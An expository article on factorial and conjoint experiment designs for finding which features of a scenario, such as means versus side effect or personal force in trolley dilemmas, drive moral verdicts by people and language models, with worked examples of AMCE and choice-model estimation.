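# Factorial and conjoint designs for finding which features of a scenario drive a moral verdict

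## The question these designs answer and the words they use

Factorial and conjoint designs are experiments that measure how much each part of a description affects a person's judgment of the whole. Market researchers use them to find out what buyers look for in a car or a hotel, and political scientists use them to find out what voters want in a candidate. Moral psychologists, and more recently researchers studying language models, use them to find out which facts about a situation produce a judgment about an act or a choice between two outcomes. Researchers write many versions of the situation that differ in known ways, collect a judgment on each, and work out which differences in the text go with differences in the judgments.

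In a case psychologists often use, Denise is a passenger on a runaway train heading toward five people. She can let it hit them or turn it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. Is it morally permissible for her to turn the train? A judge, who may be a person or a language model, answers yes and adds, "I chose this because it saves more people." How could someone check whether that was the reason for the verdict?

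The answer "yes" doesn't show which facts in the story led to it, because they were all present at once. The judge may have been influenced by the five lives against one, the change of track rather than a shove, the death that Denise foresees but does not need, or the danger that was already under way. But the judge's explanation has implications for stories the judge has not yet seen. If the number of lives decided the matter, a version with one person on each track ought to draw a different answer, or at least a less confident one. If nothing else mattered, every other story in which five live and one dies ought to draw a yes as well.

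Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put Denise's case on a public website together with the case of Frank, who stands on a footbridge and can stop the train only by shoving a heavy man into its path. Of the people who judged Denise, 89% found her act permissible, compared with 11% of those who judged Frank. Both cases weigh five lives against one, so the number of lives cannot explain the 78-point gap, though it may well be part of why so many people approve of Denise. Most participants also failed to give a justification that accounted for their judgments.

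The *verdict* is the judgment to be explained, either a choice between two outcomes or a rating of how permissible an act is. A *feature* is a property of the story that the researcher varies, such as the number of people on the side track or the way the agent brings about the death. Conjoint studies call a feature an "attribute", and experimental psychologists call it a "factor". A feature's possible values are its *levels*, such as one person or five, or a switch or a shove. A *profile* is one option in a choice, described by one level of each feature. Denise's two profiles are "main track, five victims, she does nothing" and "side track, one victim, she turns the train". A *template* is a fixed text or causal outline with slots, such as "A train is about to kill [number] people; [name] can save them by [action]". Filling the name and action slots with "Denise" and "turning it onto a side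 track" gives one story, and filling them with "Frank" and "shoving a man into its path" gives the other. A feature's *weight* is how much it moves the verdict. The *cited reason* is the feature that the judge names in explaining the verdict, here the number of lives.

### Features that occur together

Denise and Frank make a poor comparison because their stories differ in several features at once. Frank uses the man's body as the means of stopping the train, while the person on Denise's side track dies as a side effect. Frank touches his victim. He also exposes the man to a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, listed more candidates, including that Frank acts on the victim and Denise on the threat. Any one of these features could explain the whole difference in verdicts, or several could contribute.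 Recruiting more respondents would not separate their effects, because the features always change together.

Statisticians call features confounded when they vary together, so that their effects can't be separated. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, uses the word "aliased" and gives an example from a study of attitudes to immigration. The experimenters changed an immigrant's ethnicity in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin. Readers may have reacted to any of the three, or to the education, language or religion they inferred from them.

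Such confounding has led moral psychologists to wrong conclusions. In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser reported that people judge harm more harshly when the agent touches the victim. A push involves both contact and what Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, call personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim. They separated the two by giving the agent on the footbridge a pole. Pushing with the pole, which is force without contact, got about the same ratings as pushing with the hands. Dropping the victim through a trap door with a nearby switch, which involves neither, got clearly milder ratings. This evidence suggests that personal force, rather than contact, produced the earlier effect.

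Using a large collection of existing stories does not solve the problem either, because the stories also differ in unplanned ways. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, reviewed the dilemmas that most laboratories had been borrowing from one another. In one well-used set, the stories ranged from 123 to 254 words. Some questions asked about "killing" one person, which pushes people toward inaction, and others about "saving" many, which pushes them toward action. In one story the person to sacrifice was the foreman of a nuclear plant that had apparently neglected its safety rules, which made him easier to sacrifice than an innocent stranger. Some sets mixed killing with lying and stealing.

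This sort of accident produced a result in Greene's 2001 brain-imaging study, which reported that people take longer to approve of "personal" harms, such as pushing someone, than to disapprove of them. A reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues traced the whole difference to several stories in which the harm had no good justification. People rejected those harms quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. Greene accepted the correction but argued that his wider theory of moral judgment rests on other studies without this flaw.

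### Three ways to vary the features

The most direct remedy is to write two texts that differ in only one feature. Hauser and colleagues did this with two characters, Ned and Oscar, who can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track that loops back to the five. On Ned's loop stands a man whose body will stop the train. On Oscar's loop, a heavy weight behind the man will stop it, so his death is a side effect. In the study, 56% of respondents judged Ned's act permissible, and 72% judged Oscar's permissible. The difference between means and side effect therefore matters on its own, but it accounts for 16 percentage points here, compared with the 78 that separate Denise from Frank. Greene and colleagues gave the same two set-ups to 226 people and found no significant difference. Their sample was less than a tenth the size of Hauser and colleagues' sample, and the effect is small,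 so the two results are compatible.

A pair of scenarios that differ in one feature tests that feature in only one setting, with the rest of the story fixed at whatever the writer happened to choose. Testing five features this way takes at least five pairs. Hainmueller and colleagues add that respondents may react differently to a feature when they consider it alone than when they consider several together.

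A *factorial design* varies a few features and uses their combinations, all of them or a planned subset. Greene and colleagues crossed personal force with the difference between means and side effect, which gives four stories about an agent called Joe:

| | The harm is a means | The harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal force** | Joe turns the trolley onto a loop, where a man's body stops it | Joe turns the trolley onto a loop, where a weight behind the man stops it |
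| **Personal force** | Joe pushes a man off a footbridge to get to the switch | Joe runs for the switch and knocks a man off the footbridge on the way |

Each of 366 people judged one story. Ratings were markedly lower for the push than for the other three stories, which did not differ reliably from one another. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Personal force lowered ratings in the left-hand column but made no reliable difference in the right-hand column, so two studies that each tested only one column would have reached opposite conclusions about whether it matters.

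Crossing also gets more information from each answer. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, crossed three features with two levels each, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a story. The features were whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent it. The harm is a means in four versions and a side effect in the other four, and the other two features also divide the versions evenly, so every answer counts toward all three comparisons. With three separate pairs of stories, one for each feature, each answer would count toward only one comparison.

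Each added feature with two levels doubles the number of possible texts, so ten such features give 1,024 versions and twenty give 1,048,576. Features with more levels increase the number faster. Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight features, six with six levels and two with two, which allows 186,624 different candidates and more than 17 billion different pairs. Their 311 respondents rated 3,466 candidates, less than 2% of the possible ones. Using a planned subset of the combinations can keep a study small, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart, so the researcher has to assume that the complicated interactions among many features are close to zero.

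A *conjoint design* samples the grid of feature combinations instead of covering all of it. For each profile, a computer draws one level of every feature at random, and the judge usually sees two profiles side by side and picks one. In Denise's train case, one draw might put three elderly strangers on the main track and a single child on the side track, and the next might set two doctors against four retired men. Across a few thousand draws, the groups of four and the groups of one will contain about the same mix of ages and professions, so if judges spare the groups of four more often, the number of people must be the reason. The usual measure of a feature's weight is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) defines it as the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one feature changes level,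 averaged over all the other features.

Most profiles appear once or never, so a conjoint study can estimate how much age matters on average but reveals almost nothing about what people think of one particular dilemma. Given enough data, it can detect interactions between two features, but not among five or six. The average also depends on the *profile distribution*, the probabilities with which the design combines levels into profiles. If doctors are common among the victims, the estimated weight of age mostly reflects its weight among doctors. Random drawing can also produce combinations that make no sense, so in a second experiment, on immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists who had never been to college.

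Researchers also have to choose how many features to include, which *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) describes as a trade-off. With too few, respondents fill in what the profile leaves out, so the weight measured for a feature that is present also includes the weight of one that is missing. For instance, they may take "doctor" to imply a long career of saving lives. With too many, respondents get tired and start to answer carelessly.

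### Where the methods came from

Factorial experiments began in farming. The agricultural station at Rothamsted in England ran them on crops in the nineteenth century, and in 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher defended them against the common advice to investigate one question at a time. He argued that varying several things together was more efficient and sometimes the only way to get an answer.

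Conjoint analysis has a separate ancestry, which Bansak and colleagues trace to mathematical psychology. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out conditions under which one can break an overall judgment down into contributions from its parts, and named the theory conjoint measurement. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971, where it caught on because asking customers to judge a hypothetical car on paper costs far less than building a prototype. For decades respondents worked through dozens of printed profiles, and analysts relied on strict assumptions about which features could interact. Cheap computer surveys later made full randomization easy, and Hainmueller and colleagues showed that full randomization lets the analyst drop most of those assumptions.

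Sociologists developed a similar method independently. According to the abstract of a talk by the sociologist Guillermina Jasso at NYU Shanghai, it grew out of Paul Lazarsfeld's short descriptions of fictitious families, and Peter Rossi then combined the control of a factorial experiment with the variety of a social survey. Rossi called the result the factorial survey, a name that appears in the subtitle of *Measuring social judgements*, the volume edited by Rossi and Nock (1982).

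The moral dilemmas came from philosophy, where Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson used runaway trolleys to argue about when killing is permissible. Psychologists turned them into questionnaires. In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students two dilemmas with varying victims. The students' answers depended most on whether the victims were human, whether they were Nazis and whether they were kin, and less on the number of individuals. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, later combined such dilemmas with random drawing on a very large scale.

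Unlike a human respondent, a language model can answer thousands of versions without tiring, so a study can test every combination of ten features. Each version can also go into a fresh conversation, as in the tests in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). Conjoint analysis has to assume that a respondent's earlier choices do not affect later ones, and this holds automatically when a model has no record of its earlier answers. However, a fresh conversation does not provide a new respondent. Fränken and colleagues put each story to GPT-4 twenty times and treated the answers as those of simulated participants, but all twenty came from one model.

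## How a feature's weight is defined and estimated

The four main measures of how much a feature matters to a moral verdict are differences between the average verdicts in the cells of a factorial design, marginal means, AMCEs, and the coefficients of a logistic choice model. Researchers can often calculate several of these from the same set of answers. People loosely call all of them "effects", so it is easy to compare two that measure different things.

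### Differences between cell means

A cell is one combination of levels in a factorial design, and its mean is the average verdict on the stories in it. The simplest weight is the difference between the means of two cells that differ in only one feature. For Ned and Oscar, the weight of "the harm is a means" is −16 percentage points.

Crossing two features gives two such gaps for each feature, and researchers usually average them. Write m(force, means) for the mean verdict when the agent uses personal force and the harm is a means, and so on for the other cells. The main effect of force is

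½ [m(force, means) − m(no force, means)] + ½ [m(force, side effect) − m(no force, side effect)]

Suppose that 60% of people approve in every cell except the one that combines force with harm as a means, where 30% do. The gaps are −30 and 0 points, so the main effect is their average, −15 points, which doesn't match the gap in either column of the table. The difference between the gaps, −30 points, measures the interaction.

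Many analysts estimate the main effect by pooling all the stories with force and comparing them with all the stories without it. This gives the same −15 points only if equal numbers of people judged each story. If three quarters of the judges had read stories in which the harm is a means, it would give −22.5, although nobody's opinion had changed. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that pooling already averages over the other feature, with weights set by the number of people who read each story. The AMCE also averages over the other features, but handles more of them.

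### Marginal means and the AMCE

The *marginal mean* of a level is the share of profiles with that level that judges choose, whatever their other features. Let Y equal 1 if the judge chose the profile and 0 otherwise, and let E stand for an average. Then

μ(young) = E[Y | the profile is young]

When judges must pick one of two profiles, half of all profiles win, so a marginal mean above 0.5 for a level means that profiles with that level win more often than they lose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. If the two levels were equally common, their marginal means would be about 0.56 and 0.44.

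The definition of the AMCE starts from potential outcomes, the answers that a judge would give to every pair of profiles, including pairs the judge never sees. Let Yᵢ(young, r, o) equal 1 if judge i would choose a young profile whose other features are r over a rival profile o, and 0 if not. The AMCE of "young" relative to "old" is

AMCE = Σ { E[Yᵢ(young, r, o)] − E[Yᵢ(old, r, o)] } × p(r, o)

where the sum runs over all combinations of r and o, and p(r, o) is the probability that the design produces that combination.

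For example, a young doctor might be on one track and three retired men on the other. The formula takes the probability that judges save the young doctor and subtracts the probability that they would save an old doctor in the same position. It repeats this for every other combination of occupation, group size and rival, then averages the differences, counting each in proportion to how often its combination comes up in the design.

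Nobody can carry out this calculation with human respondents, because no one answers every pair. Random drawing makes it unnecessary, because it gives young and old profiles about the same mix of other features and rivals. As Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, write it, the AMCE is then the difference between two marginal means:

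AMCE = μ(young) − μ(old)

An AMCE always needs a reference level, here "old". A marginal mean does not.

In the presidential candidate experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of winning the choice by 0.14. The same respondents also rated each candidate on a scale from 0 to 1, where the penalty was 0.06. A small difference in how much someone likes two candidates can decide a forced choice, so the smaller figure does not mean that religion mattered less to the ratings.

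An AMCE also depends on which features the profiles show. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, give the example of a mayoral candidate's race. If the profile gives the candidate's race but no party, American respondents tend to assume that a Black candidate is a Democrat, and the measured effect of race includes the effect of that assumption. If the profile gives both, the AMCE of race includes only the difference that race makes once respondents know the party. Both estimates are correct, but subtracting one from the other does not isolate the part of the effect that comes from guessing the party, because race and party may also interact. Aklin and colleagues propose a second experiment in which other respondents see the profiles and guess the missing feature.

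### From answers to estimates

Suppose a study varies two features, the age of the people on a track (young or old) and their number (one, two or three). In the first choice, one young person is on the left track and three old people are on the right, and the judge saves the young person. In the second, two old people are on the left and two young people on the right, and the judge saves the young pair. The researcher gives each profile its own row and each level its own column of zeros and ones, leaving out one reference level per feature:

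| Choice | Side | Saved | Young | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reference levels are "old" and "one person", so a row with zeros in the last three columns would describe one old person.

If the design draws every feature independently, the estimate of the AMCE of youth is the share of young rows that the judge saved minus the share of old rows. A linear regression gives the same answer for all features at once:

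saved = α + β₁ · young + β₂ · two + β₃ · three + error

The estimate of β₁ is the AMCE of youth, and β₂ and β₃ are the AMCEs of two and three people relative to one.

Molitor and colleagues prove that fitting a straight line to yes-or-no answers recovers a feature's average effect even if the features interact. Because the design draws age independently of everything else, the coefficient on age estimates the average difference between young and old profiles, however complicated the judges' preferences are. In their simulation, 2,500 respondents chose between political candidates by a nonlinear rule in which party and region interacted, and the regression estimates settled near the true AMCEs as the number of respondents grew.

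The standard errors need more care, because the rows are not independent. When one profile in a pair wins, the other must lose, and a person who saves the young once will probably do it again. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by respondent, using the formula

V = [G / (G − 1)] · A⁻¹ (Σ s_g s_g′) A⁻¹

Here G is the number of respondents, X_g holds the coded rows of respondent g, A is the sum of X_g′X_g over respondents, and s_g is X_g′ times that respondent's residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted answers. The formula adds up each person's residuals before squaring them, so if one person's thirteen residuals all have the same sign, they count as one large error instead of thirteen separate ones. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend this formula when there are at least several hundred respondents. With fewer, they suggest a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate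 many times on random resamples of whole respondents.

Clustering standard errors by respondent can make them much larger. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) used a choice model to reanalyse two studies. Clustered standard errors were 1.78 times as large as unclustered ones in the study with three choices per respondent, and 3.72 times as large in the study with about thirteen. A study of a single language model has only one respondent, so researchers have to cluster by something else, such as the template.

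Using a single respondent also limits what the average E covers. In a study of people, E averages over a population, but in a study of one language model it averages over that model's repeated answers, so the resulting AMCE may not hold for any other model. Hung and colleagues had five models answer the tasks of six published conjoint studies, giving each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one. The models sometimes reproduced the direction of the human estimates but did poorly on their size, and the results varied between models.

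### The conditions behind the estimate

Comparing the success rates of young and old profiles gives the AMCE only if three conditions hold. Hainmueller and colleagues state them formally and suggest ways to check each one.

The assumption of **stability and no carryover** requires a judge to give the same answer to the same pair of profiles wherever it appears in the study and whatever pairs came before. It can fail if people get tired or judge later dilemmas by comparison with an early one. Researchers can check it by estimating the AMCEs separately for each round of choices. In the immigration experiment, where each respondent judged five pairs, the penalty for an immigrant who needed an interpreter ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across rounds, and the differences were not statistically reliable. If the estimates do differ reliably, researchers can use only each person's first answer, but this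 discards most of the data.

This stability condition is easier to meet with a language model than with a person, because each dilemma can be presented in a fresh conversation. A researcher who puts fifty dilemmas into one prompt to save money loses that advantage. The condition can also fail if the provider updates the model halfway through the study.

**Profile order must not affect the choice.** If a judge saves three old people over one young person when the three are on the left, the judge must also save them when they are on the right. In the immigration experiment, the interpreter penalty was 0.15 for the first profile in a pair and 0.17 for the second, again not a reliable difference. Language models meet this condition less easily than people, since many favour an option for its position or label. But the failure is easier to detect in a model, because a researcher can show it the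 same pair in both orders in separate conversations. A person might recognise the pair and try to be consistent.

Hainmueller and colleagues also assume in their notation that the order of the features within a profile makes no difference. They tested this by varying the row order of the immigrant profiles across respondents. The interpreter penalty ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 depending on the row, but chance could have produced that variation.

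**Random assignment of levels.** The computer must draw the levels without regard to how the judge would answer, and every combination the analysis covers must have some chance of appearing. The researcher controls both conditions, so they are no harder to meet with a model than with people. They are easier to meet in a small design, because the researcher can show the model every combination equally often instead of relying on random draws. A new risk arises when a second language model writes each story from the levels drawn. If it describes children at greater length than adults, the estimated weight of age will include the effect of the longer description.

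Some studies report AMCEs without randomly assigning features. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 62 moral stories from four published papers, had two experts label which features each story contained, and computed AMCEs for people and for language models. The original researchers had varied features on purpose, but stories from different papers also differ in plot and wording. The weight estimated for personal force may therefore include the effects of other things that the stories with shoving have in common.

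### When the design forbids some combinations

Many designs exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a child who is a doctor. Age and occupation are then no longer independent, and the simple difference between success rates goes wrong. Suppose that a design draws children and adults equally often, and draws evenly among the occupations open to each. Judges save the profiles at these rates:

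| | No occupation given | Student | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Child** | 54% | 54% | excluded |
| **Adult** | 36% | 44% | 58% |

Overall, judges save 54% of children and 46% of adults, a gap of 8 points. But a third of the adults are doctors, whom judges favour, and none of the children are. The fair comparison uses only the two occupations that both children and adults can have. The gaps within them are 18 and 10 points, and the AMCE is their average, 14 points.

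Hainmueller and colleagues obtain this figure from a regression that adds a term for the linked features:

saved = β₀ + β₁ · child + β₂ · student + β₃ · doctor + β₄ · (child × student) + error

In the example β₁ is 0.18 and β₄ is −0.08, so the AMCE of being a child is β₁ + ½β₄ = 0.14. Doctors get zero weight in this average, so the 14 points describe the effect of age only among people who are not doctors. The study can't show the effect of age among doctors because it includes no child doctors. A researcher who cares about a rare combination can have the computer draw it occasionally instead of excluding it.

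### The logistic choice model and its exchange rate

The AMCE requires no theory of how a judge decides. Economists and marketing researchers have usually started with such a theory, the random utility model, which Acharya and colleagues trace to the economist Daniel McFadden's work in 1974. The model gives each profile a value, which is the sum of a fixed amount for each of its features plus a random term, and the judge picks the profile with the higher value. If the random terms follow a certain standard distribution, the probability of choosing the left profile is

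P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b₁ · (lives on left − lives on right) + b₂ · (young on left − young on right)

"Young" is 1 for a young group and 0 for an old one. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the weights.

Suppose a judge has b₁ = 0.5 per life and b₂ = 1.0 for youth. If one young person is on the left and one old person is on the right, the life counts cancel, so v = 1.0 and the probability of saving the young person is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. If three old people are on the right, v = 0.5 × (1 − 3) + 1.0 = 0, and the probability is 0.5. With four old people, it falls to 0.38. Youth is worth b₂ / b₁ = 1.0 / 0.5 = 2 lives to this judge. This ratio is the exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution.

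The calculation assumes that the contributions of the features add up. Youth here adds 1.0 to the value of a whole group, whatever its size, so the judge is also indifferent between five young people and seven old ones. Someone who thinks each young life deserves extra weight would not be indifferent, and the model would need another term for youth multiplied by number. Acharya and colleagues regard additivity as the most important assumption and the exact shape of the probability curve as secondary.

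The size of the coefficients also reflects how consistent the judge is. If the coefficients double from 0.5 per life and 1.0 for youth to 1.0 and 2.0, the probability of saving one young person over one old person rises from 0.73 to 0.88, but the judge would still trade youth for two lives. A language model's coefficients can therefore change with the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, even if its exchange rate stays the same. If a model is so consistent that some weighted sum of the features predicts every answer, the best-fitting coefficients grow without limit, and the software returns very large numbers or an error. The difference between success rates can still be used in that case.

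The formula uses only differences between the two profiles, so it gives identical profiles an even chance of being chosen. To represent a judge who favours the left side, v needs an extra constant, as in the conjoint model in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022). With a constant of 0.4, the judge would choose the left of two identical profiles 60% of the time. This constant is worth estimating for language models because it measures how far they violate the condition about profile order.

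### Why the exchange rate and the AMCE differ

Suppose a study shows this judge groups of one, two or three people, young or old, with every level equally likely. Averaging the choice probabilities over all possible pairs gives a marginal mean of 0.61 for young groups and 0.39 for old ones, so the AMCE of youth is 0.22. If the groups instead contain one, five or nine people, the AMCE falls to 0.13, even though youth is still worth two lives to the judge. It falls because the number of lives almost determines the choice in most pairs.

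The AMCE measures how much more often a group would survive if it were young, in choices like those in the study. It is the number to use for estimating how often a system's verdicts would depend on age in a given set of cases. The exchange rate measures the trade-off the system makes, expressed as the number of lives that would make up for the difference in age. The AMCE depends on the mix of cases but assumes nothing about how the judge combines the features, while the exchange rate's accuracy depends on the choice model used to estimate it.

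A researcher can check the choice model by comparing the AMCEs it predicts with the estimates from the simple regression. If the model is right, the two should match. Acharya and colleagues did this for a 1,191-respondent experiment on political candidates and found the two nearly the same. A mismatch may mean that the model leaves out an interaction, although in a small sample it may also be noise.

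Both measures can hide disagreement among judges. In the candidate experiment, the average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero, which could be mistaken for indifference. When Acharya and colleagues let the coefficients vary with respondents' characteristics, such as party, age and education, they estimated that 83% of respondents preferred a female candidate, most of them only slightly. The average effect of describing a candidate as "empathetic" was also near zero, but respondents split almost evenly, with Democrats mostly in favour and Republicans mostly against.

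Exchange rates are also hard to average across judges, because the average of their ratios can differ from the ratio of their average coefficients. If a second judge gives youth the same 1.0 but each life only 0.1, youth is worth ten lives to that judge. The two judges' exchange rates then average six lives, but dividing their average coefficients, 1.0 by 0.3, gives 3.3. The same problem arises with a single language model if its coefficients change between templates.

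## Dilemmas generated from causal templates

Changing only one feature of a story is especially hard when the feature is a moral distinction. A writer can make a victim older by replacing one word, but the difference between a means and a side effect depends on how the story's events are connected. Some researchers therefore start from a causal template, which fixes those connections, and have a language model fill in the slots to produce as many stories as they like.

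### From a moral distinction to a graph

A causal graph has a point for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effect. If the harm is a means, the arrows form a chain from the act to the harm to the good outcome, as in Ned's loop, where the man's body stops the train. If the harm is a side effect, separate arrows run from the act to the good outcome and to the harm, as in Oscar's loop, where the weight stops the train.

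To tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect, one can remove it from the causal graph, keep the act, and check whether the good outcome still occurs. With nobody on the loop, the train in Ned's case would come round and kill the five, whereas in Oscar's case the weight would still stop it.

When harm is unavoidable, the graph has another arrow into the harm, from a cause outside the agent's control. Either the agent's act or this outside cause is enough to produce the harm, and since the outside cause always operates, the harm happens whatever the agent does. For an omission, the harm happens if a cause other than the agent operates and the agent, who could block the harm, does not step in.

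Crossing these features can change more than the researcher intends. If a stranger were about to push the man off Frank's footbridge anyway, the harm would be both a means and unavoidable. The man's body would stop the train whether or not Frank pushed, so Frank's push would save nobody. The act would still save the five if the harm were an unavoidable side effect, so making the harm unavoidable removes the point of acting only when the harm is a means. The template can prevent this by specifying that the good outcome depends on the agent's act.

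### How OffTheRails builds a story

Fränken and colleagues used these three features to generate a set of dilemmas called OffTheRails. They adapted the method from Gandhi and colleagues, who filled causal templates to produce 5,000 tests of whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs.

The template has slots for an agent, an action open to the agent, a good the action would achieve, a harm it requires, another cause of the harm, which the agent could prevent, and an outside cause that nobody could prevent. GPT-4 fills the slots, and the researchers combine the resulting sentences into stories.

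GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both in one response. Results from Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble recognizing which was which. They gave an earlier OpenAI model passages from moral stories and asked whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The model was right 57.9% of the time, below the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

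Fränken and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. First, GPT-4 wrote the version with harm as a means and the version with harm as a side effect in separate requests, and people supervised the results. Then, without further supervision, GPT-4 extended each version into four by making the harm avoidable or unavoidable and the agent's part an act or an omission. Fifty scenarios with eight versions each gave 400 stories.

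One of the scenarios concerns Noor, an architect, and a city park. These are three of its versions, all with the harm labelled a means:

| | Avoidable harm, act | Unavoidable harm, act | Avoidable harm, omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who renovates the park** | Noor | Noor | A colleague of Noor's |
| **Good** | Better facilities | Better facilities | Better facilities |
| **Harm** | Residents lose the park for a while and are disappointed | The same | The same |
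| **If Noor did otherwise** | No harm | The same harm, because the city has ordered construction | No harm |
| **What Noor does** | Renovates | Renovates | Does not stop the colleague |

Each change also alters something other than the feature it targets. The city's order makes the harm unavoidable, but it may also suggest that the authorities approve of the work, and it makes the sentence seven words longer. The omission version adds a second person, who now does the renovating.

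The label "means" is also doubtful. The facilities would improve even if the residents did not mind losing the park, so their disappointment fails the deletion test and looks more like a side effect. At most, closing the park is a condition for doing the work. The template's wording makes this confusion easy, because in the published examples "as a means to" introduces the renovation rather than the harm.

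### What people and models made of the stories

A comparison of means and side effects would be unfair if the stories in one group described worse harms. To check for this, Fränken and colleagues had 80 people rate single sentences from ten scenarios on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. Half of the sentences described a harm and half a good. Each scenario had a mild version and a severe version, and both the harm and the good were greater in the severe one. One group of participants used a reversed scale, in case people favoured one end.

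Ratings of harm and good did not differ credibly between the means and side-effect versions, so the two groups of stories were about equally harmful and equally beneficial. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones (95% credible interval 1.32 to 1.53), but great goods scored only 0.69 points better than mild ones (0.59 to 0.81). According to the statistical model, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

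The researchers used only the mild versions in the main experiment because they had found earlier that severe harm can overshadow the other features. If nearly everyone condemns an act for its harm, ratings are already close to the bottom of the scale, and other features can lower them only slightly. Mild stories avoid this problem, but the resulting weights may not apply to stories in which people die.

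In the main experiment, 100 people each judged 16 stories from the ten scenarios, which gave 20 ratings for each of 80 stories. They rated whether the agent's conduct was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The researchers estimated the weights with a regression that allowed for differences between people and between stories:

| Difference in average rating | Permissible | Intended |
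|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 [−0.16, −0.03] | 0.19 [0.11, 0.27] |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 [−0.31, −0.18] | 0.33 [0.25, 0.41] |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 [0.02, 0.15] | 0.03 [−0.06, 0.11] |

As the researchers predicted, people were less willing to permit a harm that was a means rather than a side effect, or that the agent could have avoided. The researchers also predicted that people would judge acts more harshly than omissions. They report no credible effect of this feature, but their interval for permissibility runs from 0.02 to 0.15, which excludes zero and so meets their own criterion for a credible effect. Unless the table contains a misprint, people found it slightly more permissible to cause the harm than to let it happen, the reverse of the prediction, and this effect was almost as large as that of means versus side effect.

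Fränken and colleagues suggest that the second person in their omission stories may explain the missing effect. The agent in these stories lets a colleague do something harmful, rather than letting a train run its course as in a trolley case, and readers may hold people responsible for that. They suggest that the effects are weak in general because readers could assume that someone else would have renovated the park if Noor had refused, which blurs the line between avoidable and unavoidable harm.

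They also gave the same stories to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both released in 2023. GPT-4 gave lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means or was avoidable, but its ratings did not differ between acts and omissions. Claude 2.1 showed a similar pattern. Both models' ratings correlated with people's, though less closely for intention than for permissibility. These results are part of the method's history and provide little evidence about current models.

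### Checking that the text changes only the intended feature

The ratings of harm and good rule out one unwanted difference between the stories, but they do not show that readers understood the harm as a means. The intention ratings are indirect evidence that readers did, since people usually think an agent intends a means more than a side effect, though a difference in wording could also have changed those ratings. A more direct check would be to give a separate group of readers the deletion test, asking whether the facilities would have improved even if the residents had lost nothing.

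Later studies control the text more tightly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what models judge right with what they do. Each scenario has a second version in which mundane filler replaces the sentence about the incentive to misbehave. The same method would have kept Noor's stories the same length, for example by adding an equally long clause about the construction schedule to the avoidable version. Other versions change the moral norm at stake but keep the same level of harm, as rated by a model that did not write the text. The model that wrote a story may be a poor judge of it, since what it was asked to produce could influence its rating.

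Another approach limits how much the writer model may change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the model to changing exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, and at most 10% of the text. This limit keeps length and plot stable, but a single word can still matter. For example, changing "the colleague" to "the trainee" could greatly alter the verdict.

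*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) includes the model that writes the texts in the causal graph. It generates texts such as CVs from an explicit set of equations, changes one property, and has the model write the text again with the same persona, the same source document and no randomness in its output. If the changed property influences others in the graph, those change too, so a researcher has to decide which effect to measure. In a CV, more years of experience might also bring a more senior job title, and the weight of experience depends on whether the title stays fixed.

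### Newer sets of generated dilemmas

The closest successor to OffTheRails is the Moral Dilemma Simulation, from Yang, Xu and colleagues' *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026). It crosses personal force, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits, which gives eight versions of each of 23 dilemmas. It also varies the characters' species, race, profession and age, for 84,240 samples in total. Each dilemma comes both as plain text and as an image of the scene with the text inside it.

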